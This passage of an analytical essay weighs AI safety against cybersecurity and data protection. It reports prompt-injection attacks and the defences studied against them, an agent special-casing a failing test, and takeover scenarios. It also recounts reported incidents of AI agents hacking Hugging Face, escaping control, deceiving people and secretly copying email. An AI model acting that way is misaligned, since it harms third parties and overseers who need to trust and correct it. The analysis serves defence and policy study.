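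Tymshare's problem is solved if the compiler opens the notes file with the customer's permission instead of its own. This works because the programmer knows which file name came from the customer. But a language model computes each request to use a tool from everything it has read, so nobody can reliably tell whose text produced the request. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable".

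He concludes that developers should assume an attacker whose text reaches the model can use every tool the model has, and should choose another technology if they couldn't tolerate the result. He also advises them to enforce the limits with ordinary code outside the model. In *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, a companion to the NCSC's 2023 post, Martin R had already suggested putting a rules-based system on top of a model to block damaging actions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists several tools that now do this, including Progent, which applies fixed rules to each tool call so that an agent has only the permissions it needs.

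The NCSC also endorses a rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of anyone whose text it reads. A stranger who emails a company can't open its files, so a model that has read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to open them either.

This rule is almost too strict for the recruiting system. Applicants can submit a CV, but they can't approve interviews, see other people's CVs, or score their own, so a model with an applicant's privileges couldn't do the job. The designer has to find some small task for the model whose output is safe to accept even if the applicant controls the model completely.

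### Screening CVs with a confined model

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose six designs based on one principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. One of their case studies is a recruiting system much like the NCSC's, and it works roughly as follows:

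1. A model reads the recruiter's request and the job advertisement, but none of the CVs. It draws up a form with fields such as years of experience and highest degree.
2. For each CV, the system starts a separate model that has no tools and sees no other CV. This model fills in the form.
3. Ordinary code checks the form. A field for a number accepts only a number, so hidden instructions can't travel any further.
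4. Ordinary code ranks the forms and shows the recruiter the best few candidates.

The attack in the NCSC's example can still succeed against this design. The hidden line in the CV may fool the model that reads it. That model might enter 15 years of experience instead of 3, and the applicant might get the interview. But the applicant can't mark down rivals, get at their CVs, or send an email from the company's account. This design limits what an attacker can gain, though it doesn't make the attack fail the way a parameterised query does.

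That is a reasonable result for a recruiter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that applicants can already move up the ranking with a particularly good-looking CV. A recruiter who reads the shortlisted CVs in full may catch the exaggeration, whether it comes from the applicant or from a manipulated model.

The recruiter may also want to know why a candidate came first. A model that hasn't read the CVs can write a template such as "Candidate X has Y more years of experience than the next candidate", and ordinary code can calculate Y from the forms. The explanation can't contain a sentence planted in a CV, but it also can't mention anything the model didn't anticipate. An applicant who wrote the software the employer uses would get no credit for it unless the form had a suitable field.

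### The cost in unfinished tasks

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe such losses only in words, but other researchers have measured them for CaMeL, a design Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. In CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any untrusted text. When the program needs that text, a second model, which has no tools, reads it. The system also labels every piece of data with its source, and ordinary code checks the labels before each action.

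This approach can block legitimate actions. Suppose a customer asks a banking agent to pay a bill saved in a file. The program opens the file, has the second model extract the payee and the amount, and calls the payment tool. Somebody other than the customer wrote the bill, so both details carry an "untrusted" label. If the bank's policy requires trusted details for payments, the code blocks the payment even when the bill is genuine.

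In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) compared CaMeL with their own agent, Randori, on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that read planted instructions. They ran each task three times without an attack. Randori always checks labels, but its program can declare exceptions for particular pieces of untrusted data, though only before it reads any untrusted data. The paper also reports results for TypeGuard, another team's system, on a different set of tasks.

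| System and model | What the stricter setting changes | Tasks completed, looser setting | Tasks completed, stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Turns on label checks | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | Turns on label checks | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Randori, Qwen3.7-plus | Forbids exceptions | 36 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | Forbids exceptions | 31 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
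| TypeGuard | Turns on policy checks | 15 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

The checks stop CaMeL and TypeGuard from completing almost half of the tasks they could otherwise complete. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 16 different banking tasks, so the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points either way. Garby and colleagues also have a rival design to promote, but TypeGuard's similar loss makes it less likely that they just ran CaMeL badly.

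The gain in security looks small by comparison. Across both models, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded against CaMeL without the label checks, and none of 588 succeeded with them. Most of the protection came from writing the program before reading untrusted text, since about two-thirds of the attacks needed an action that the program would never contain. Stopping the last 1 per cent of attacks may still be worth losing nearly half of the completed tasks, because the benchmark tries a fixed list of attacks, whereas a real attacker who found one that worked would use it again.

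A better design can recover some of the loss. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. It also labels data, but it hides untrusted text from the planning model only when reading it would restrict what the agent could do next. With the same kind of policy enforced, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent on GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. With the policy switched off, the extra mechanisms reduced completed tasks by 6.3 per cent.

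A system can also ask the user to approve an action instead of blocking it, which lets more tasks finish but interrupts the user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES that tries to avoid actions that need approval. Prudentia completed 73.2 per cent of tasks with a human-involvement score of 19.2, while FIDES completed 75.7 per cent with a score of 36.8. Nearly halving the interruptions is probably worth completing 2.5 percentage points fewer tasks, because people who approve requests all day stop reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers can become a safety risk.

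Ordinary code can also have security flaws, as OpenAI learned when its agents escaped the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Researchers have found leaks in some of the published designs.

### Bad choices among permitted actions

Even a perfectly confined agent can still choose badly among the actions left to it. Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting, limits outgoing network requests to make it harder for an attacker to extract a user's data by planting text for ChatGPT to read. OpenAI acknowledges, in a description quoted by Willison (2026), that such text could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of ChatGPT's answers.

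Randori failed in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, and both failures involved a choice of this kind. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. Code that checks where data came from can block every payment based on the file or allow every one. It can't recognise the fraudulent request, because the genuine one would have come from the same file. A list of approved payees would block the attacker's payment, but also the first payment to any legitimate new payee, such as a plumber.

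An agent can make the same sort of mistake without an attacker. Costa and colleagues note that models misread what users want and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that tidies a user's files and, with full access to the computer, might accidentally delete many of them. They can limit it to choosing a category for each file, so that the worst outcome is a file in the wrong folder, but some jobs can't be limited that much.

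A narrower token would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. But an agent whose job is to delete old storage volumes needs permission to delete them. The company can protect the volumes it knows it will always want. For the rest, a permission check can't distinguish a correct deletion from a disastrous one, because they differ only in whether anybody still needs the volume. Both use a valid token and an approved tool, and neither involves text from a stranger.

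Programming agents have this problem all the time, because they can't fix code without permission to change it. Suppose a function should calculate 20 per cent tax, but it returns 5 for a price of 50. A test checks that the result is 10, and a programmer asks an agent to make the test pass. The agent could correct the formula, change the test to accept 5, or add a line that returns 10 whenever the price is 50. All three are edits to project files, and all three make the test pass. Locking the test file prevents the agent from changing the test, but not from adding the special case for 50, which leaves the tax wrong for every other price. Somebody has to read the change, or the developer has to train the model so that it usually corrects the formula.

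Even when agents need this much freedom, ordinary code can make some of their bad choices easier to undo. Version control keeps earlier versions of each file, and a delay on deletions would have given PocketOS time to cancel its agent's request. Neither helps once an email has been sent or money has reached a thief's account.

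## Are AI failures small enough to learn from?

Backups and delayed deletions let people undo an agent's mistake, provided somebody is still in a position to undo it. The argument for treating AI safety as cybersecurity takes that for granted when it assumes that failures are usually small enough to learn from. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, objected to the assumption ten years ago. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, reason roughly as follows (the second author appears to be a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker):

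1. Every security system eventually fails.
2. Cybersecurity can live with that, because most losses are partial and the defenders get another chance.
3. A single failure of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, may be total and final.
4. AI safety therefore needs zero failures, while cybersecurity only needs fewer.
5. Zero failures is unattainable.

The same paper recommends borrowing from cybersecurity. Yampolskiy thought that failures of narrow AI, which does one kind of job, such as filtering spam, matter about as much as security breaches. He also expected many of the software industry's development and testing techniques to help people build more general systems. He made an exception for the industry's practice of giving an almost complete version to willing users and asking them to report problems, because a superintelligent system's first serious problem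 might leave nobody to report it.

### Does every safeguard eventually fail?

Yampolskiy calls his first premise the "Fundamental Theorem of Security", but he supports it with examples, not a proof. People have picked locks, escaped from high-security prisons and counterfeited money. If a security system hasn't failed yet, he advises waiting longer, so no observation could count against the premise.

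Whether a safeguard must eventually fail depends on how its yearly risk changes. If the chance of failure stays at 1 per cent a year, the safeguard has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century (0.99¹⁰⁰) and will almost certainly fail in the end. But if engineers halve that risk every year, the chance that it ever fails is at most 2 per cent (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …).

Barak writes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that about one commercial flight in 16 million now ends in a fatal accident. Deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold, though, and he doesn't think AI developers have that long. They also have no single outcome to track, whereas aviation can track whether planes land safely.

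Yampolskiy concludes that the best anyone can hope for is a "probabilistically safe" system. His argument shows that nobody can promise success, but not that the work is futile. If a failure would be irreversible, cutting its probability from 10 per cent to 1 per cent is a major improvement.

### Could people survive a hostile superintelligence?

Barak rejects the idea that one misaligned superintelligence would necessarily doom humanity. He compares such a system to North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear weapons and a leader he considers one of the most "misaligned" people who ever lived. If today's North Korea had existed 200 years ago, it might have ruled the world. Now it is poor and isolated because other countries are stronger. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

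Yudkowsky and Soares use almost the same gap in time to argue the opposite. Lawfare quotes them comparing humanity's fight against a superintelligence to an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army. Both sides agree that a 200-year lead wins wars, but they disagree about whether anyone on humanity's side would have the modern army. Barak accepts that people would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity.

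His argument therefore requires many superintelligent systems, most of them well behaved. He treats intelligence as roughly proportional to computing power, which people can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. The defenders must have much more of it than the attackers. In the comments on *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he says their lead should resemble America's over North Korea, not over Russia. He also assumes that well-behaved systems will discover dangerous technologies first and have time to prepare. Finally, he assumes that beyond some point each further increase in the death toll becomes much harder to achieve, so killing everyone would be extremely difficult.

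One reader replied that superintelligent systems would compress about 100 years of technological progress into five. This would produce many lethal technologies, and the defenders would have to stop every one. If there were ten, and the defenders had a 95 per cent chance against each, their chance of stopping all ten would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, if the outcomes were independent. If a single factor decided all ten, such as whether the defenders had enough computing power, the chance would be 95 per cent. Correlation helps the defenders here because one failed defence is enough to lose, although it weakens layered monitors.

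Barak answered that he saw no reason for defence to be infinitely harder than attack. The reader agreed but imagined an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825. Stopping it would have taken finite resources, but far more than people at the time could have gathered in a few years. This seems a good reply, because the reader questions Barak's assumption about time without disputing his assumption about ratios.

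Another reader doubted that AI systems would balance one another as countries do, because the most powerful system could copy itself and different systems might become misaligned for the same reason. In that case, computing power that Barak had counted as defence would be on the attackers' side. Someone else expected systems from different companies to have quite different values. Researchers have found that models from different companies make correlated errors, which gives some support to the concern about shared misalignment, but the experiments tested the models' answers to questions rather than their aims.

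Barak says he isn't guaranteeing safety. His conditions also limit how much his argument can reassure AI developers. If the defence is well-behaved superintelligent systems, somebody has to make most such systems safe before humanity can survive a failure in one of them.

### When a mistake removes the means of correction

Yampolskiy also thinks that failure is binary, because people either control a superintelligence or don't. Failures of today's systems come in degrees. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks this is already happening, and he cites the agents that broke into Hugging Face and took over part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI later regained control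 of the agents.

Even when many failures are recoverable, one may not be. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) gives the example of Viking 1, a probe that NASA landed on Mars. Its engineers knew nobody could repair it there, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. This cut off contact permanently, so NASA couldn't send another update to fix the mistake.

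This suggests a more careful version of Yampolskiy's premise. Mistakes vary in size, but one that destroys people's ability to correct mistakes is final, however small it looked beforehand. Such a mistake doesn't have to kill everyone. In the discussion of *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a reader imagined a hostile AI that starts with 0.1 per cent of the world's resources and destroys 99.95 per cent of its opponents. The survivors would have about 0.05 per cent, half as much as the AI, and would probably never catch up. So even if Barak is right that extinction is very hard to bring about, people might not be able to recover.

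Developers can experiment on weaker systems first, but Yudkowsky doubts that they will learn enough from them. Lending somebody ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because a thief can see that ten dollars isn't worth stealing. Similarly, an AI that reasons well won't expect to defeat its developers when it can't, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do if it could. He also describes Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993, probably because fuel vapours had leaked and built up over 11 months in zero gravity. No test on Earth would have reproduced those conditions exactly.

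A commenter pointed out that several of the researchers Yudkowsky seems to be answering accept that there will be a first critical attempt, but disagree with him about how much earlier experiments will carry over to it. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's examples couldn't settle that question. The criticism is fair, because lost space probes show that good engineers can miss something but don't provide a failure rate for AI.

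### Two ways to lose a billion dollars a year

Cybersecurity's habits depend on the size of individual losses. Suppose one industry has about 1,000 independent incidents a year, each costing $1 million. Another faces a single kind of disaster that would cost $1 trillion and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year. Both lose $1 billion a year on average.

| | Frequent small losses | Rare huge loss |
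|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Standard deviation of the yearly cost | About $32 million | About $32 billion |
| Losses expected in ten years | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Chance of ten years without a loss | Practically zero | 99% |

The first industry can count its incidents, find the common causes and check whether a new precaution makes incidents less frequent. An insurer can set a premium a little above $1 billion and be fairly confident of covering the claims. Staff also get practice, because the industry handles about three incidents a day.

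The second industry can learn almost nothing about its risk from its own history. Even if the true risk were ten times as high, at one in 100 each year, the industry would have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster, so a decade without one is poor evidence that the risk is low. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without a disaster. An insurer that collected $1 billion a year would need a thousand years of premiums to pay a single claim. This calculation does not apply to human extinction, because nobody would remain to claim or pay.

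AI safety has to deal with both kinds of loss. Database deletions and agent hijackings happen often enough for the first industry's methods to work. They are also evidence about a much larger failure, to the extent that it would share their causes, such as training that rewards cheating. But if the largest failures would come from abilities that today's systems lack, a long record of small incidents could give developers unwarranted confidence.

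### Security's own record of learning

Some security professionals think their field learns badly even from the losses it survives. *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common*, an essay in a security newsletter, describes a complaint by Dug Song, who founded Duo Security. Song said that a plane crashes the same way only once or perhaps twice, because investigators study the flight recorders and the industry changes its designs. Attackers, however, breach companies the same way repeatedly, and sometimes the same company for the same reason. He gave no figures, but the organisation that fixed the same website flaw with a new filter every year fits his description.

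The newsletter's writer shares Song's frustration but considers the comparison unfair. The physics behind a crash doesn't change in response to an investigation, while attackers look for a way around each new security control. Aircraft and cars are also far more standardised than company networks, each of which has its own software and settings. People investigate plane crashes thoroughly because crashes kill people, whereas most victims of a data breach get a new bank card and most companies accept breaches as a normal part of doing business.

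That last reason is a problem for the argument that AI safety should follow cybersecurity because failures are survivable. Small losses make it possible to learn from failures but also easy to put off doing so. A company that can absorb the same loss every year may never pay for the redesign that would prevent it.

Aviation is probably the better model for many accidents involving AI agents. When a faulty reward causes an accident, no attacker adapts to the investigation, and every copy of the model has the same weights, much as planes of one type share a design. Investigators can trace the cause, and the developer can change how it trains the next model. But the next model may behave differently in other ways too, and jailbreaks involve attackers who adapt. Identical copies also share weaknesses. The newsletter describes thousands of companies that used the same network product and suffered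 breaches together when somebody found a way into it.

Neither field offers a model for a failure that nobody survives. Aviation doesn't either, because it became safe by investigating crashes. Yudkowsky's example of engineers who get one attempt at each mission is closer. They prepare obsessively, and he says they succeed partly because they refuse projects that nobody understands well enough. He thinks building a superintelligence with current methods is such a project. Applying that standard would mean deciding not to build it, which goes well beyond what a security department normally has the authority to recommend.

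### Were the incidents of 2026 useful warnings?

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many people called the incident a "warning shot" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By late August OpenAI was using the phrase too. Booth notes that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. The damage was limited partly because of where the agents happened to go.

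Hugging Face survived the attack and learned something from it. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that the staff instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines, to go through more than 17,000 logged events. Hugging Face now advises companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

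OpenAI stopped treating the intrusion as mainly a security issue, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It also paused training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools, and delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A spokesperson said in November that OpenAI had introduced safety requirements that might slow its releases, according to Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026), which cites Axios. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of one model to strengthen security. Companies rarely make such costly changes over an incident they regard as trivial.

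Earlier warnings had achieved less. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, cites a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring of models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra precautions followed. If that account is right, OpenAI resembled the companies in Song's complaint until its agents broke into someone else's systems.

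The dates in Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and in the reports by SMARTmania and Hindustan Times make it less clear that the many disclosures since then show nobody learned from July either.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, possibly OpenAI's, tried to hack a Canadian government website | 28 May and 9 June | Late September |
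| OpenAI's models got into Australian government websites without permission | June | OpenAI apologised on 28 September |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 9 October |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a person to approve malware | Summer | 23 October |
| An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly | A few weeks before disclosure | 18 November |

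The first three happened before OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so they aren't evidence that anyone ignored the lesson. They came to light afterwards partly because people were looking. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether such incidents have become rarer since, because that requires knowing the number of comparable agent runs as well as the number of failures. Portfolio similarly objects that the warnings from company insiders reported by Axios came without comparable measurements of how well developers can supervise their models.

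The email incident happened after the July attack. The agent never ran its scripts, and no email left the system. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may have come from training meant to help models resist prompt injection. If so, fixing one weakness helped cause another, as the battery update did on Viking 1, but this time the engineers could still send a correction.

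## The argument for treating AI safety as data protection, and where it fails

Several AI incidents in 2026 became public months after they happened, mostly when the companies chose to disclose them. A European company that loses its customers' data usually has 72 hours to tell a regulator. Contrasts like this make data protection an attractive model for AI safety.

The argument is that the instruments of data protection law should also make AI developers attend to safety. Organisations neglected privacy for as long as they lost little by doing so. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, then required many of them to appoint a data protection officer, assess risky projects in advance and report breaches, with fines large enough for a board to notice. AI developers have a similar incentive to neglect safety, because they gain from moving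 quickly while other people bear much of the risk.

This argument holds only if data protection instruments have improved privacy and whatever made them work is also present when the danger comes from an AI system. A language model doesn't have to resemble a customer database for the argument to hold.

### The GDPR's instruments and their nearest equivalents

Three AI laws contain duties that look like the GDPR's. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many kinds of AI system. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Both put their heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

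| | GDPR | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Before any processing likely to put people at high risk | Some users of high-risk systems assess effects on fundamental rights; developers of the largest models assess systemic risks | Large developers publish summaries of risk assessments by the day of release, and normally report on internal use every three months | As in SB 53 |
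| **Officer** | Independent data protection officer in some organisations | None | None, but safety staff who disclose dangers have legal protection | None, but large developers name three contacts |
| **Incident report** | 72 hours | High-risk systems: 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive incidents; largest models: "without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, plus a 24-hour warning if lives are in imminent danger |
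| **Maximum fine** | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for breaching these duties; €20 million or 4% for breaching basic principles | €15 million or 3% for most breaches; €35 million or 7% for banned practices | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In both European columns, the higher of the two amounts normally applies. The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

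The AI Act connects its impact assessment to the GDPR's. Under Article 27, as adopted in 2024, an organisation that has already met some of the requirements through a data protection impact assessment adds to that assessment instead of starting again. Neither this link nor the similarity between the two duties shows that the drafters copied one from the other.

New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents only resembles the one in European privacy law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, with a duty to report only once an incident had definitely happened. Legislators got her to accept 72 hours and a duty that starts with a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. The article's account doesn't mention European privacy law. New York's cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers also use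 72 hours, so the legislators had an example in their own state.

The clearest borrowing is between New York and California. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a 2026 amendment gave New York the same revenue threshold as California and brought its penalties closer to California's.

### Assessments and officers

Suppose a car rental company wants to analyse how its customers drive and automatically refuse the ones it considers dangerous. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, it has to assess the plan before starting. An assessment is always needed when systematic automated evaluation of people leads to legally significant decisions, according to *Data Protection for Organisations*, guidance from Malta's regulator, the IDPC. The company has to describe the processing and its purpose, ask whether it needs all this data, and set out the risks to drivers and its precautions.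 If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires it to consult the regulator before going ahead. Even a company that decides it needs no assessment has to record why, as Helbing explains in *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)*.

Under SB 53, a large developer instead writes its own "frontier AI framework", including how it decides that a model's abilities could be catastrophic and what it does about them. It has to publish a summary of its risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" a model's release. But a model can cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Release is a more sensible deadline for a web page that stores addresses, which has nothing to leak until then. Both state laws cover internal use through the three-monthly summaries, but by the time a summary arrives, the risk it describes may have passed or already caused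 harm. Neither law has an equivalent of Article 36.

The AI laws are stricter on disclosure. A developer's framework and the summaries it issues at release are public, while an organisation can normally keep its data protection assessments private.

AI safety laws have little that compares with the GDPR's data protection officer. Articles 37 to 39 require one in public bodies and in organisations whose main business involves large-scale monitoring of people or handling of sensitive data. The officer advises the organisation, checks that it complies and deals with the regulator. The employer can't tell the officer how to do this work or dismiss them for doing it. The RAISE Act's three contacts only have to receive official inquiries.

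SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns, but doesn't create a post like that of a data protection officer. If an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents discloses a serious danger, the company can't retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person each month what they have done about the warning. These protections are useful, but they might not have changed much at OpenAI, where executives reportedly already knew of two employees' concerns about poor monitoring. If so, the problem was getting anyone to act. A data protection officer can also fail to persuade executives, but is at least guaranteed direct access to top management.

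### What counts as an incident

The state laws' deadlines matter less than the events that start the clock. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- Somebody steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 people dying or suffering serious injury, or of more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
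- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The GDPR's threshold for reporting is far lower. An organisation has to report any breach, including an accidental loss, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The PocketOS deletion might have been reportable in Europe, but it would not be a critical safety incident in California or New York, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

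SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face intrusion either, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The gap came partly from late changes to the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. SB 53's whistleblower section still has a broader definition, under which a theft of weights counts if it damages property.

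OpenAI's timeline shows the drawback of the definition. If a law had required OpenAI to report the takeover of an internal service, which its responders discovered on 5 July, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. A report wouldn't have stopped the tests by itself, and it might have left out what mattered most, because OpenAI's responders hadn't understood the agents' messages. But it would have given somebody outside the company a chance to ask about the takeover.

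OpenAI now wants California to go further by amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. These incidents would include conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, a description that closely matches the July intrusion.

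The U.S. House of Representatives bill *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also widen the definition. It uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for catastrophic risk, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, counts three kinds of critical safety incident in the bill that require no harm, including loss of control of a model. Its writer, who isn't a lawyer, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, with a report due in 72 hours. The writer also thinks no networked test environment can be made truly secure. If both points are right, developers would have to file many reports.

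That problem has also arisen in data protection, and European governments want to relax the breach-reporting rule in response. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed a position on amending the GDPR. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that organisations would have to report a breach only if it was likely to put people at *high* risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. The European Parliament hasn't yet adopted its own position, so the 72-hour deadline still applies. If the Council's position becomes law, New York's deadline for reporting AI incidents will be shorter than Europe's deadline for reporting data breaches.

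Data protection law and the state AI laws also differ in who is told about an incident. Under Article 34 of the GDPR, an organisation usually has to tell the people affected if a breach puts them at high risk, so that they can change a password or watch their bank account. Under the state AI laws, reports go to officials and are exempt from public records requests. California will publish anonymised totals from 2027 and New York from 2028. Neither law requires a developer to warn the victim. Hugging Face found the intruders itself, and would have had to do so under these laws too.

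### Fines that a developer would notice

The GDPR has had an effect partly because its fines are large, so applying its approach to AI depends on having large fines too. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion a year, the GDPR's maximum fine for skipping a required impact assessment would be 2 per cent of turnover, or $400 million. A fine of 3 per cent under the AI Act would be $600 million. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which equals about 26 minutes of the company's turnover.

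Both states had considered higher penalties. Morrison Foerster reports that New York's original maximums were ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California's bill had also started at $10 million. Both laws require smaller frontier developers to report critical incidents but penalize only large developers for failing to report them.

Under the RAISE Act, the listed penalty for a large developer that fails to file a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The act also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement, which sounds more serious than a fine. But Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that a state spokeswoman gave no details of how New York would act against companies that don't register.

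A company may still obey a law with small fines because a lawsuit by the attorney general is embarrassing and customers may ask about it, but the argument relies on a different mechanism. Europe's AI Act fits the argument better because its maximum fines exceed the GDPR's.

### Did the GDPR protect anyone's privacy?

The historical part of the argument is hard to establish, because privacy rules might change what companies write down without changing what they do with data.

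There is evidence that the GDPR reduced tracking. The economists Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz used records from a company whose software ran on many online travel sites. They compared sites that the GDPR covered with sites that it didn't, before and after it took effect. The number of consumers the company could observe fell by about 12.5 per cent, which they attributed to people using their new right to refuse tracking. The people who remained could be followed for longer and were worth more to advertisers, which offset part of the companies' loss.

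This measurable gain in privacy came from individuals opting out, which people can't do with a cyberattack by someone else's AI agent. The study includes little about what data protection officers, assessments or breach notices achieved, and those are the instruments that AI safety could borrow.

The GDPR also had drawbacks. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel estimated that it drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Such a large drop probably included useful apps, though some of those lost may have been bad for privacy. SB 53's drafters seem to have had this kind of drawback in mind, since the law's preamble mentions "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

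For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the legal scholar Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives of firms that sell compliance products, watched product demonstrations and read the industry's own literature. He concluded that symbols of compliance, such as ineffective training courses, audits and paper trails, were taking the place of actual protection. He calls the process legal endogeneity. A law sets a vague standard, and companies develop checklists to show that they meet it. Lawyers, regulators and judges come to accept the checklists as proof, so the regulated companies largely decide what the law means.

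Suppose the rental company fills in an impact assessment for its driver-scoring plan. It writes under "necessity" that the data is necessary to improve safety, and under "measures" that staff have completed privacy training. The form is now complete, the regulator may never ask for it, and the engineers build what they would have built without it.

An interviewer for the privacy training company TeachPrivacy described Waldman's later book on the subject, *Industry Unbound*, as an "eviscerating critique" with many points that needed an answer, but still thought that many privacy laws and company programmes were generally a good thing. This is a judgement rather than a finding, but it points to a limit of Waldman's method. Interviews can show that much compliance is hollow, but not how companies would have behaved with no law at all.

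Waldman's criticism applies to AI law with some force. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, and both require it to explain how the framework incorporates industry consensus best practices. The industry therefore writes much of the standard that the state will judge it by. If a company promises in its framework that staff will review alerts from every high-risk test, it keeps that promise even if the reviewers don't understand what they read. A developer can also lower its risk of a violation by promising very little.

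New York has a few defences against this. The RAISE Act requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each subject, while SB 53 requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Infobae reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will work with the state's AI office to review the frameworks. Publication also helps, since researchers and competitors can read a framework and point out that it is empty. But they may not be able to tell an empty framework from a good one, because they can't see the models in training or the tests.

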